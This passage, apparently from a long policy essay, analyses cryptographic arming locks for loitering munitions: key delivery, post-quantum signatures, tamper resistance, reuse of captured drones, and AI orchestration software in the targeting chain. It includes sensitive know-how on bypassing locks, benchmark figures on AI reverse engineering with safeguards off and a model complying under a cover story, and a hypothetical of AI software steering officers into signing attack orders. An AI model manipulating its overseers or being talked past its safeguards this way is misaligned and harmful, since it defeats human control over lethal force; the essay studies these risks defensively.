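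### Keys in receivers, shells and bombs

Armed forces already load keys into large numbers of GPS receivers, which need them to use the encrypted military signals. The U.S. order *Marine Corps Military Global Positioning System (GPS) Cryptokey Loading Compliance* (2018), in force until July 2025, required users to load a new key every year. They were also supposed to load a group key that let the receivers get further keys over the air. Units in combat could ask for a waiver, but not for critical tasks such as coordinating weapons delivery.

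Even so, people don't always use the keys. After a 2011 test of military GPS equipment, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recommended "emphasizing/enforcing" the use of keyed receivers. A GPS receiver without a key can still use the civilian signal, so a busy unit can skip loading the key. A munition with a fail-closed lock wouldn't arm without a key, which would give soldiers a stronger reason to load the keys but also a stronger reason to get rid of the lock.

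Guided artillery shells are the most encouraging precedent. Before firing, a soldier holds a fuze setter against the shell. The setter wirelessly supplies power and sends the target's position, satellite data and GPS keys. Army slides from NDIA (2006) show that this takes about 4.5 seconds, including a check that the shell has received valid data. At that rate, setting 10,000 shells one after another would take 12.5 hours. The crew has to handle and set each shell anyway, so the keys add almost no labour.

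Later Army slides from NDIA show that the setter also gives the shell the precise time. An arming lock could get its clock setting in the same few seconds just before launch, without an extra step.

Planning has gone much less smoothly for the StormBreaker glide bomb, also called the Small Diameter Bomb II. An aircrew can redirect the bomb after release through Link 16, a military data network that it needs keys to join. DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*, which covers the release of 59 bombs from F-15E fighters, reports that planning took an average of more than 50 minutes per weapon, against a limit of five. It attributes much of the delay to slow, error-prone entry of cryptographic data and a poor process for drawing exclusion zones.

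The National Security Agency (NSA) sets the rules for cryptography in American weapons. These rules required planners to split each key into several parts, so nobody could verify the keys on the aircraft, the bomb and the planning computer until the mission was due to start. In October 2020 the Air Force asked the NSA to waive some of the rules.

| Example | Time per munition | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
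| Guided shell with a fuze setter | 4.5 seconds | 12.5 hours |
| Manual loading, as assumed above | 1 minute | 167 hours |
| StormBreaker planning in the tests | 50 minutes | About 8,300 hours |

The comparison is unfair because the 50 minutes include all of StormBreaker's mission planning, and a loitering munition may not need to join a network like Link 16. However, an authorization token must also specify an area, so somebody would have to draw the boundary as well as load the keys. StormBreaker is a useful model because it already has functions that an arming lock would need. In the tests, crews aborted an attack by command and used an exclusion zone that they could override.

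Practice seems to help only slowly. When the first operational squadron used the bomb, according to The War Zone's *StormBreaker Mini Glide Bombs Take Longer To Load Onto Strike Eagles*, it needed "a fair amount of troubleshooting". The Air Force hoped that preparation would eventually take about as long as for its other bombs. But in February 2024 a failure to load the correct keys led the Navy to cancel two of seven attempts to complete its remaining tests, as DOT&E reported. (Aviation regulators had not cleared the bomb to use Link 16 for one of the two, so that attempt would have failed anyway.)

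### Controlled items

Some cryptographic equipment is subject to custody rules even before anyone uses it. Weinstein and colleagues cite a 2011 Defense Department instruction that required the control links of armed drones to use "Type 1" encryption, the kind that the NSA certifies for classified information. They list four reasons why the available Type 1 devices didn't suit small guided weapons:

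- Someone had to keep the devices under physical control at all times.
- An enemy could recover a device from a weapon that failed to explode.
- The devices were too big for a small guided round.
- Keys came from the NSA or the Defense Department with certificates that expired, and expiry made the weapon useless.

The complaint about size may be out of date, since the inventors first applied for a patent in 2015, and they also had their own design to promote. The custody problem is harder to dismiss, because nobody can guard a munition after launch. The inventors propose using equipment that counts as unclassified until someone loads a key, and loading the key only at launch. A lock that checks tokens with a public key should be even easier to exempt from custody rules, because it contains no secret that can authorize an attack, but the NSA would have to agree.

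The American and Ukrainian governments do not appear to have published how their small attack drones received keys in 2025 and 2026. The nearest wartime precedent is the registration of Ukraine's Starlink terminals in February 2026, which worked for the vast majority of users. But adding a terminal to a central list is much easier than loading a key into a munition, and a terminal is online whenever someone uses it.

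### The Tornado over Kuwait

Code delivery can also fail during a war, as it did in the first days of the invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a US Army Patriot battery mistook it for a missile that homes in on radars. The battery fired and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the inquiry.

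The battery had interrogated the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a radio signal. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of code, unencrypted Mode 1 and encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but its crew had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.

The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry thought this might have made the codes harder to get. It also left the crew with a poorer picture of the airspace.

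Missing codes were one of several causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack. If the fault disabled every mode, loading the Mode 1 codes wouldn't have produced a reply either. The inquiry still concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. It also criticized the Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of aircraft routes.

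The Patriot system treated a missing reply as a sign of an enemy, whereas a fail-closed arming lock would have kept the weapon disarmed if it received no code. That would have saved the Tornado, but it would have left the battery defenceless against a real missile, and the crew had only about a minute to decide.

The accident is therefore good evidence about delivery but only weak evidence about what locks would do. Units that move fast or deploy before their equipment are the most likely to miss a key change, and they may also be the ones in contact with the enemy. An army could give such units keys for several periods in advance, but this would expose more keys if the enemy overran them. If it used certificates instead, it could send the next few weeks' worth ahead, since they aren't secret, but it would still need to protect the officers' signing keys.

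Another lesson is to test codes after loading them. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 system before engine start and found it working. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a further check after every takeoff. StormBreaker's crews similarly couldn't verify their keys until mission time. A launcher for locked munitions could send each one a harmless signed test message and show the operator which munitions rejected it, in time to fix them.

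### When the mathematics weakens

A digital signature protects a munition only while nobody can work out the secret key from the public one. That became less certain for some of the algorithms in use in early December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

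*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two older families of public-key algorithms. He did not name a broken algorithm, but a designer of arming locks should take the advice seriously because Ed25519, a common modern signature only 64 bytes long, uses an elliptic curve.

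On 2 December, the NSA urged organizations to move faster to the new standards for quantum-resistant encryption, list the public-key algorithms they use, and deal with equipment they can't update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). New acquisitions for national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. National security systems include weapon systems, according to an NSA presentation (Stern, 2026, *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*).

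Munitions are a difficult case because they can stay in storage for decades. The guidance system of the Army's Excalibur shell needed a shelf life of more than 20 years, according to McHale. A munition built in 2026 with a fixed Ed25519 key could still be in a bunker in 2046. If someone learned to break the algorithm in the meantime, they could compute the root secret key from the public key in any captured munition and issue themselves certificates. They could then arm every stolen munition that uses that root key, and sign abort messages to disarm the army's own munitions.

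Encrypted messages need protection earlier than signatures do, because an enemy can record them now and read them years later. A forged signature is useful only while some munition still accepts it, so the army is safe if it replaces the key before forgery becomes practical. But if a munition accepts any new root key signed with the old one, an enemy who has broken the old algorithm can install a root key too. The update therefore has to depend on a different kind of signature, and the factory has to build in support for it from the start.

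Stern's presentation lists LMS and XMSS as suitable algorithms for signing software and firmware. Both rely only on hash functions, which also produce software fingerprints. Each key can sign only a limited number of messages, which is inconvenient for daily tokens but acceptable for an update every few years. Stern also wants all new hardware to be upgradable to full quantum resistance.

If some munitions have keys that cannot be updated, an army could use the oldest of these first, return these munitions to a depot for new chips, or keep them under guard and stop relying on the lock. Updating the other munitions does not help if they still accept old signatures, because an enemy could forge one. Stern makes the same point about networks, where almost nothing short of cancelling the old credentials gives real protection.

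The new standards may not last for 20 years either. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) examined a separate discovery by Anthropic about the mathematics behind ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard. The attack needs a quantum computer and far more than 2^1000 operations, even against the smallest version, so it is not a practical threat. But the group expects the attack to improve. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no system in service was affected.

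CIRG recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and making each scheme easy to replace. For an arming lock, combining schemes would mean requiring an Ed25519 signature and an ML-DSA signature on every token, so an enemy would have to break both.

### Longer signatures on a slow link

Post-quantum signatures are much longer than the ones they replace. The table shows transmission times on a radio link that carries 1,200 bits per second. Its last column adds both signing officers' certificates, counting only the keys and signatures in them.

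| Algorithm | Signature | One signature | Two signatures | Two signatures and certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 0.4 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 2 seconds |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 16 seconds | 32 seconds | 82 seconds |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 31 seconds | 62 seconds | 158 seconds |

The NSA's list includes only ML-DSA-87, so an American munition would have the longest times. Using Ed25519 alongside ML-DSA-87 adds less than half a second per signature.

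Signature size doesn't matter for a token that arrives by cable before launch, but it matters a great deal for an abort, because a munition flying at 100 km/h covers about 860 metres while it receives one ML-DSA-87 signature. Long messages also fail more often. If the link sends data in 64-byte pieces and loses 1% of them at random, an Ed25519 signature arrives intact 99% of the time and an ML-DSA-87 signature only 48%, unless the sender adds error correction or repeats the missing pieces.

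The broadcast that could get renewals through jamming would be affected most, because it carries only about 33 bits per second. At that rate, one ML-DSA-87 signature would take more than 18 minutes to send, which is too long for a renewal that lasts two minutes.

Designers can avoid signing the renewals at all by using a chain of hashes, much as Galileo does to authenticate its satellite data. For a 40-minute mission with a renewal every two minutes, it would work like this:

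1. Headquarters picks a secret random number, hashes it, hashes the result, and continues until it has done so 20 times.
2. The officers sign a token that contains the last hash. The munition receives the token and the certificates by cable, where their length doesn't matter.
3. For the first two-minute period, headquarters broadcasts the 19th hash. The munition hashes it once and checks that the result matches the token.
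4. For each later period, headquarters broadcasts the value one step further back. A munition that has missed some renewals just hashes the new value more times.

An enemy can't work backwards from one value to the next, and replaying an old value renews only a period that has already passed. With SHA-384, a hash function on the NSA's list, each value is 384 bits long. Sending one takes about a third of a second at 1,200 bits per second and 12 seconds on the slow broadcast.

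The same method works for an abort. The officers include the hash of a second secret number in the token, and headquarters releases that number to cancel the attack. Anyone who stole the number could disarm only those 24 munitions.

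## Whether a lock can survive capture

Signatures, certificates and hash chains protect a munition only while its security chip works as its designers intended. An enemy who captures the munition can take it to a workshop, open it and tamper with the chip.

*Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) argues that the critical question for any locked device is whether an opponent can get "unsupervised access" to it. The paper is mainly about bank cards and pay-television decoders, but it also pieces together an account of nuclear weapons from open sources. The chips Anderson and Kuhn broke are now obsolete, but their reasoning about who has the advantage still applies.

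### Why a cheap munition is harder to protect

Nuclear weapon designers assumed that a hostile government would sacrifice some of its stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. But that government would have only a few bombs, and soldiers would be searching for them. An army that overruns a depot may have hundreds of identical loitering munitions and months to study them, so it loses very little if it ruins one.

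If each attempt to defeat a lock has a 5% chance of success and otherwise destroys the munition, a captor with 20 munitions has a 64% chance of at least one success, and a captor with 60 has a 95% chance. These figures probably understate the advantage of capturing more munitions, because people learn from failed attempts. Anderson and Kuhn describe a laboratory that worked out the layout of a commercial processor in two weeks, and say such work usually takes about six copies of a chip.

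The weapon's size and complexity also matter. By their account, officials considered a PAL sufficient only if it could be buried in the core of a large and complex weapon. The officials didn't think they could keep a capable opponent out of simple weapons, such as the nuclear demolition charges that special forces could carry by hand, so they stored these in containers with their own sensors. A loitering munition is a simple weapon in this sense, and it has to leave its container before anyone can use it.

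### Four things a captor might want

A captor who defeats one part of a munition doesn't necessarily get what they want, so it helps to separate their possible aims.

| Aim | What the captor gains | What a well-designed lock does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the keys | The power to authorize other munitions, if they share a secret | Resists |
| Alter the software | A munition that accepts false authorizations or ignores its limits | Resists |
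| Bypass the interlock | A munition that can detonate without any authorization | Slows the captor down |
| Reuse the airframe and explosive with new electronics | A weapon that no longer has a lock | Almost nothing |

A munition that checks authorization tokens with a public key does not hold the key needed to sign them, but it may hold other secrets, such as the keys for encrypted GPS signals or the secret key it uses to decrypt a mission key before launch.

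Altering the software is a more serious threat to the token design. A captor who can replace the public key in the munition with one of their own doesn't need the army's secret signing key. The usual defence is to store the root public key in memory that can't be rewritten and have the chip check a signature on its own software at every start-up. Changing only the AI computer's software would not be enough, because that computer has no connection that can close the interlock.

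### Keeping keys in and changes out

A secure chip is designed to stop anyone from reading or changing its contents, even if they have the chip in a laboratory. Bank cards and phones contain secure chips.

The record of such chips is mixed. In the 1990s a European signals security agency described one family of processors as the most secure on general sale. Kuhn extracted all the secrets from several pay-television systems that used it. Working in a student laboratory, he needed less than three months and about $300 of equipment besides an ordinary computer. The attack exploited a design mistake without breaching the physical protection.

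Chips have improved a great deal since then, but skilled attackers still break some of them. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) cites a successful attack on a security chip with strong tamper resistance, and says a basic problem is that attackers often have more than one chip. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*, point out that a device that decrypts its own software must contain the key, so in principle someone can extract it.

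Designers can add sensors that detect an intrusion and erase the keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about AI chips, describes enclosures wrapped in a fine conductor. A circuit keeps measuring the conductor's electrical properties, and a break or a hole changes the measurement.

The sensors need power, which is hard to supply to a munition in a crate. Anderson and Kuhn thought a small lithium cell could maintain a protected memory for ten years, because the memory drew less than a millionth of an ampere. Over ten years, that is at most about 88 milliampere-hours, well within the capacity of a coin-sized battery. But the battery would also have to power the sensors, and a munition may stay in storage for 20 years.

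*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a way to do without the battery. The device calculates its key from physical measurements of its enclosure and never stores it. If anyone cuts the enclosure while the power is off, the measurements change and the device can't recreate the key. This would suit a stored munition well. However, *Technical Options* warns that calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks on a running device. For those, it recommends adding active sensors that respond in milliseconds.

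If a captured munition can fly and arm without its key, erasing the key protects only the key itself. Designers should therefore encrypt something the munition can't operate without, such as its flight software or AI model.

### False alarms

A sensor that erases keys can also erase them by mistake. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of bank-card chips with a circuit to detect one kind of attack. The circuit caused so many false alarms when the card powered up that the card's operating system stopped using it.

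A munition has to withstand much harsher conditions than a bank card. Soldiers drop the crates, the temperature may change by 60 degrees between a winter night and a summer afternoon, and a catapult or gun launches the munition with a violent shock. If the sensors wrongly erase the keys of 1% of munitions a year, 18% will be useless after 20 years. In a stockpile of 10,000, that is about 1,800 munitions, and crews may discover the failures only when they try to launch.

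Less sensitive alarms would reduce this loss but make intrusion easier. Munitions could test themselves whenever they have power, so technicians find the dead ones in the depot. An army could also reload erased keys under guard, but would then have to protect the reloading equipment.

### What the security levels mean for a munition

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment, has "four increasing, qualitative levels of security", according to NIST, which publishes it. The physical requirements below follow summaries by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) and in AMD's *Physical Security*.

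| Level | Main physical requirements | Value after capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Very little, because the owner never gets to inspect it |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating; opening a cover or door triggers immediate erasure of unprotected secrets | Can protect keys while the sensors have power |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure, plus protection against abnormal operating conditions and deliberately induced faults | The best protection for keys, with more sensors that could give false alarms |

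An arming lock would need at least level 3 protection for its keys. Even then, the levels are qualitative, so a commander can't tell from a certificate whether the lock will hold for a day or a year.

Equipment at the upper levels is usually guarded as well. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) gives the example of the level 3 modules that protect keys for Amazon's cloud customers, which erase their keys as soon as they detect tampering but also sit in data centres that strangers can't enter. The same paper mentions a commercial IBM module that Anderson studied and found to be well protected against physical attack. But Anderson and Kuhn advised anyone who must be nearly certain of not losing a key to use explosives and guard the device too.

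A munition already carries explosives, and a small charge could destroy the chip. But the charge would add to the danger for soldiers who handle the crates and civilians who find a munition that failed to explode. I would leave the charge out of most cheap munitions, because in the token design a captured chip can't authorize anything.

Designers also have to decide what goes inside the sealed assembly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the need for cooling and fast connections to the outside as obstacles to sealing AI hardware, and says more research is needed to increase confidence in such measures. A security chip produces little heat and needs only a few wires, so it is much easier to seal than the AI computer. The interlock belongs in the same assembly, because otherwise a captor could ignore the chip and tamper with the interlock directly.

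### Protection for a $500 drone

The Hornet, an American-made strike drone that Ukraine uses, weighs about 15 kilograms at takeoff and costs an estimated $5,000 to $12,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. The table compares three kinds of protection with a $5,000 Hornet and a small $500 drone. The costs and weights of the protection are rough assumptions.

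| Protection | Assumed cost | Assumed weight | Share of a $5,000 drone's price | Share of a $500 drone's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure chip of the bank-card type | $1 | Under 1 gram | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Chip, interlock, sensors and battery in a sealed block | $50 | 50 grams | 1% | 10% |
| Module of the kind that banks put in servers | $5,000 | 500 grams | 100% | 1,000% |

The secure chip is so cheap that there is little reason to leave it out. The sealed block is practical on a Hornet, where its 50 grams is about 0.3% of the takeoff weight, but an army buying a million $500 drones would pay $50 million for it. The server module makes no sense on either drone. Anderson and Kuhn think even major banks wouldn't tolerate the expense and inconvenience of nuclear-style protection.

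### Bypassing the lock or throwing it away

However well the chip protects its contents, it still has to control a circuit, and a captor who reaches the circuit beyond the interlock can bypass the chip. Burying the interlock inside a sealed assembly makes this slow and dangerous, as it did for PALs inside nuclear weapons, and some attempts will destroy the munition or kill a technician. But a cheap munition has much less structure to bury the interlock in, and nobody will come to recover the munition. The interlock is subject to the same limit that an unnamed senior official at a military agency described to Anderson and Kuhn for chip protection, which can at most impose "cost and delay" on a capable and motivated opponent.

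The captor can also discard the electronics and fit new ones, because nothing in the wings, motor or explosive verifies who controls them. A nuclear weapon is different because it can damage the parts that produce a nuclear explosion, and those are extremely hard to replace.

Replacement parts for drones are easy to find. Ukrainian analysts counted 93 foreign parts, 52 of them American, in a new Russian cruise missile (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia’s new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology*). If a country under heavy sanctions can get such parts for its missiles, it can probably get a new flight computer for a captured drone.

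The cost of replacing a captured drone's electronics also limits how much protection is worth buying. Suppose new electronics cost $600 per drone, including labour. Once bypassing the lock costs more than that per drone, the captor will replace the electronics instead. Raising the bypass cost to $6,000 would do nothing further to prevent reuse, although it might still help to protect secrets inside the chip.

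The lock still reduces what the captor gets. A drone with replacement electronics may have to rely on a human pilot or a simple autopilot, because the original AI software is gone. That would have been a greater obstacle for ISIS in Mosul than it would be for Russia, which already has its own autonomous drones.

### What happened to captured drones

The best-known capture is of an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone that came down in Iran in December 2011 and that Iran displayed almost intact. Iran said its forces had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later unveiled aircraft with the same flying-wing shape, and Israel shot down a drone of similar design in February 2018. The RQ-170 carried no weapons, so its capture isn't evidence of how an arming lock would hold up, but a captor can copy an aircraft's shape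 by looking at it, whether or not they recover the keys and data inside.

Russia's capture of a Hornet is closer to the present problem. Euromaidan Press, relying on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reports that Russian forces took the drone apart and reverse-engineered its hardware, but did not obtain the software that makes it effective. However, the report comes from the side that uses the drone, and it gives no evidence of why the Russians failed to obtain the software. Encryption may have prevented it, but so may crash damage.

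The Russian drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia had much less protection because their targeting code was unencrypted. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked the same model of Nvidia computer to four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile. Analysts therefore already know this hardware when they recover a new wreck from these families.

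Encryption would have made the investigators' work much harder and hidden some of the best evidence that the drones chose their own targets. An arming lock doesn't have to cause the same problem, because a signed token isn't secret and the munition could store it unencrypted.

Ukraine routinely studies wreckage. NV's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026) reports that Ukraine records every component recovered from Russia's jet-powered drones, with serial numbers. Laichter's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes government researchers examining a device that navigates by measuring the Earth's magnetic field, which they had found only a week or two earlier. A lock designer should expect an enemy to examine a captured lock this closely within weeks of the munition's first use.

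In April 2025, *Ukraine's Trojan Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) reported that some Ukrainian drones carry malicious code that interferes with attempts to reuse them. The code can damage USB ports, block reprogramming or let someone take over a reused drone remotely, according to SAN's *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations*. Euromaidan Press, summarizing a Forbes article, adds that the code might reveal the location of Russians who fly captured drones, and that it requires no extra physical resources.

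None of these reports measures how often the code works. The code should hinder captors who connect to the original electronics or use them to fly the munition, but not captors who replace the electronics, because the code then never runs. It therefore mainly protects against reading and altering the software.

### What AI changes

Working out how a machine works used to take rare skills and a lot of patience, especially when its software was available only as compiled code, the form a processor runs. AI models have made analyzing that code much cheaper. Mandel and colleagues cite SRE-Bench, which gives models standard analysis tools and compiled programs they haven't seen before. GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the tasks. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program, even though it refused some of them. With its safeguards off, it solved 88% on the first attempt and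 99.2% within four.

AI models' refusals would not protect a munition for long. The same paper reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, refused openly harmful requests but complied 64% of the time when given a plausible cover story. A modified version complied with every request, and an army studying captured weapons could use that version.

These results are about software the analyst already has. Mandel and colleagues treat hardware mainly as a barrier in front of the software, and somebody still has to get through it before a model can read the program. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, had broken into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, but this test did not involve sealed hardware.

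Designers should therefore assume that an enemy who extracts a lock's program will understand all of it within days. This weakens a lock that depends on keeping its design secret much more than one that depends only on secret keys. The army can also use the same models to look for mistakes before it fields the lock.

Once munitions are in the field, the enemy has the advantage, because if a captor finds a flaw, technicians have to find and update every munition that contains it. A small program with one job is easier to get right the first time, which is another reason to keep the security chip separate from the AI computer.

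### One munition at a time

The most valuable protection against capture is to give each munition its own secret key, so that a key extracted from one will not work on the others.

Separate keys also add to the labour of reusing a captured stockpile. Suppose an enemy captures 500 munitions and needs three technician-days to extract each key. Extracting 500 separate keys would take 1,500 technician-days, or 150 working days for a team of ten, whereas a shared key would have to be extracted only once. The team would probably get faster with practice, and it might well replace the electronics instead of extracting the keys.

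Separate keys don't help against a mistake that every munition shares. Mandel and colleagues recall that Sony signed PlayStation 3 software using a value that should have been random but was reused, which let researchers calculate its secret signing key from published signatures. If an army's signing equipment made the same error, an enemy could calculate the key from intercepted tokens and authorize every munition that trusted it, without opening any of them. A flaw in the chip's program could be nearly as bad, because a method that works on one munition would work on the others, though the captor would still need physical possession of them.

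Anderson and Kuhn recommended designing systems so that an enemy can break into a moderate number of devices without causing a disaster. Public-key cryptography helps because the few secrets that could compromise every device can stay in a vault. Giving each device its own key also limits what an enemy can learn from a captured one. An enemy who spends a month breaking into one munition may be able to use it, but the key inside won't arm another.

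## What a valid code proves when AI systems are in the chain of command

AI systems at headquarters can draft orders, display them and ask the officers who hold the keys for approval. If the software can get those officers to sign, it does not need to break a munition's lock. The signatures will be genuine and the lock will open, even if no officer gave the attack any thought.

### What a signature check shows

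A successful signature check shows that a particular message was signed with a particular secret key and hasn't changed since. It also provides the assurance described in NIST's *Digital Signatures*, that "the claimed signatory signed the information", but only if nobody else can use the signatory's key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) therefore tells signatories to guard their keys. It also warns that following the standard doesn't make a particular product secure.

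Schneier (2000), in *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, argued that a valid digital signature proves mathematically only that the key was in the computer when it calculated the signature. He had signed thousands of documents by typing a passphrase and clicking "OK", and each time he had to trust the program to sign the text he intended.

For an arming lock, a valid signature leaves four questions open:

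- Did a person decide, or did a program use the key?
- What did the person see before signing?
- Was it true?
- Was the person free to refuse?

Some systems attack unless somebody objects in time. Burak Oktenli argues in his article for the Modern War Institute that such a system in practice acts without authority whenever it finishes something before a human can intervene. A fail-closed lock gives an officer a little more freedom to refuse, because the weapon stays locked unless the officer signs. But the lock can't detect that a superior has ordered the officer to sign, or that officers who refuse too often lose their posts.

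### Software in the middle of the chain

Consider a headquarters that works like this:

1. Sensors, such as drone cameras and radars, report vehicles.
2. Orchestration software combines the reports, picks out likely targets, assigns munitions to them and drafts an authorization token.
3. A staff officer checks the draft and signs it.
4. The commander reads it and signs too.
5. The security chip in each munition checks both signatures and the other fields, then closes the interlock.

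Armies already use software for much of this. Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers. According to CSIS, it now takes in reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, and analyses live video with AI. The Pentagon's equivalent for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System.

In July 2026 CSIS argued that the decision to kill is moving from the munition to this software. People usually apply the US directive on autonomous weapons to drones and missiles, but CSIS wants it to cover orchestration software as well. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 had ordered the directive updated within 90 days. CSIS somewhat overstates how far the change has gone, since by its own account a commander still makes the decision in a typical drone strike. But it expects that the software will soon select and attack targets without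 an operator.

An arming lock sits at the far end of this chain, so it can check only what reaches the munition.

| What the AI system does | Does the lock open? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the order, which both officers sign | Yes | Both signatures are genuine, however little thought went into them |
| Controls the screen on which the officers read the order | Yes | The chip checks the signed token and has no record of what was on the screen |
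| Sends more requests than the officers can examine | Yes, for each one they sign | A hurried signature is mathematically as good as a careful one |
| Holds a signing key that an officer delegated to it | Yes, if the other required signature is there too | The chip checks the key and can't tell who or what used it |
| Chooses targets inside a valid authorization | It is already open | The officers approved a class of targets, and the software reports a match |

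If an AI system has no key and can't get the officers to sign, the munition stays locked, however capable the system is, unless it can steal the keys, break the signature's mathematics or find a flaw in the lock. Arming locks provide this protection even if the AI system behaves badly.

### How people judge a machine's advice

If the software only drafts the order, what a valid code proves depends on how carefully the officers check that order. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could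 change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to answer the question, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets were better at the task in practice rounds, but the difference in switching remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this.

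Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because only about half of the trials had correct advice, so it would mean that people rejected almost nine in ten correct suggestions. It may include trials in which people's first answer was already right and they kept it.

Another experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found much more deference in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images in succession, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

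| | 135 people, in a laboratory | 423 people, online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The participants weren't selected for military experience, and Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real targeting. Still, the important difference between the experiments for arming locks is that the cadets could check the advice against the picture, while the people in the drone simulation had only their memory of it. An officer who reads the software's summary of a target without seeing the video is closer to the people in the drone simulation.

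Time pressure probably makes things worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, participants relied more on the AI when they were short of time, and wrong advice seemed to do more damage.

Telling officers to distrust the software does not solve the problem either. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

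### A signing device with its own screen

Suppose both officers read an order for open country, but their computers sign a token for a town ten kilometres away. The lock would open over the town. Keeping the key in a secure chip doesn't prevent this if the chip signs whatever the computer sends it.

Schneier suggested a small hand-held computer with its own screen and keyboard, used only for reading and signing. Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, a draft for an internet standard, describes a newer version of this idea, which engineers call "what you see is what you sign". For an arming token it might work as follows:

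1. The orchestration software sends the token to the officer's signing device.
2. The device turns the token's fields into plain text and displays it on its own screen.
3. The officer reads the text and approves it on the device.
4. The device signs both the token and a hash of the displayed text, using a key that never leaves the device.
5. The security chip in the munition produces the same text from the token and checks that its hash matches.

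In Thallapelly's design, the text on the trusted screen comes only from the fields of the action. Software requesting a signature therefore can't add a comment there such as "confirmed by two sources", though it can still show those words on any other screen in the room.

The device protects the link between the text and the signature. Thallapelly states that it doesn't prove that anyone read or understood the text, that the display showed the text accurately, or that the facts are still true. If the facts have changed since the approval, the signature will still match the text even though the text is out of date.

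Areas are also awkward to display. A rectangle's four corners take eight coordinates, and few officers could tell from those numbers that the area contains a town. A map would be much clearer, but a map program is more complicated and gives an intruder more to attack. Schneier had the same worry about opening word-processor files on a signing device. A reasonable compromise is a simple map that technicians load in advance, with towns, borders and hospitals marked.

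The device should sign only when somebody presses a button wired directly to it, perhaps after entering a PIN, so that software elsewhere on the network can't sign on its own. The human-intent signal in nuclear weapons follows a similar principle. But a button press doesn't show that the person had read the screen or was free to refuse. A duress code, like those on some burglar alarms, might help an officer threatened with violence, but not one whose superior simply expects a signature.

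### More requests than anyone can read

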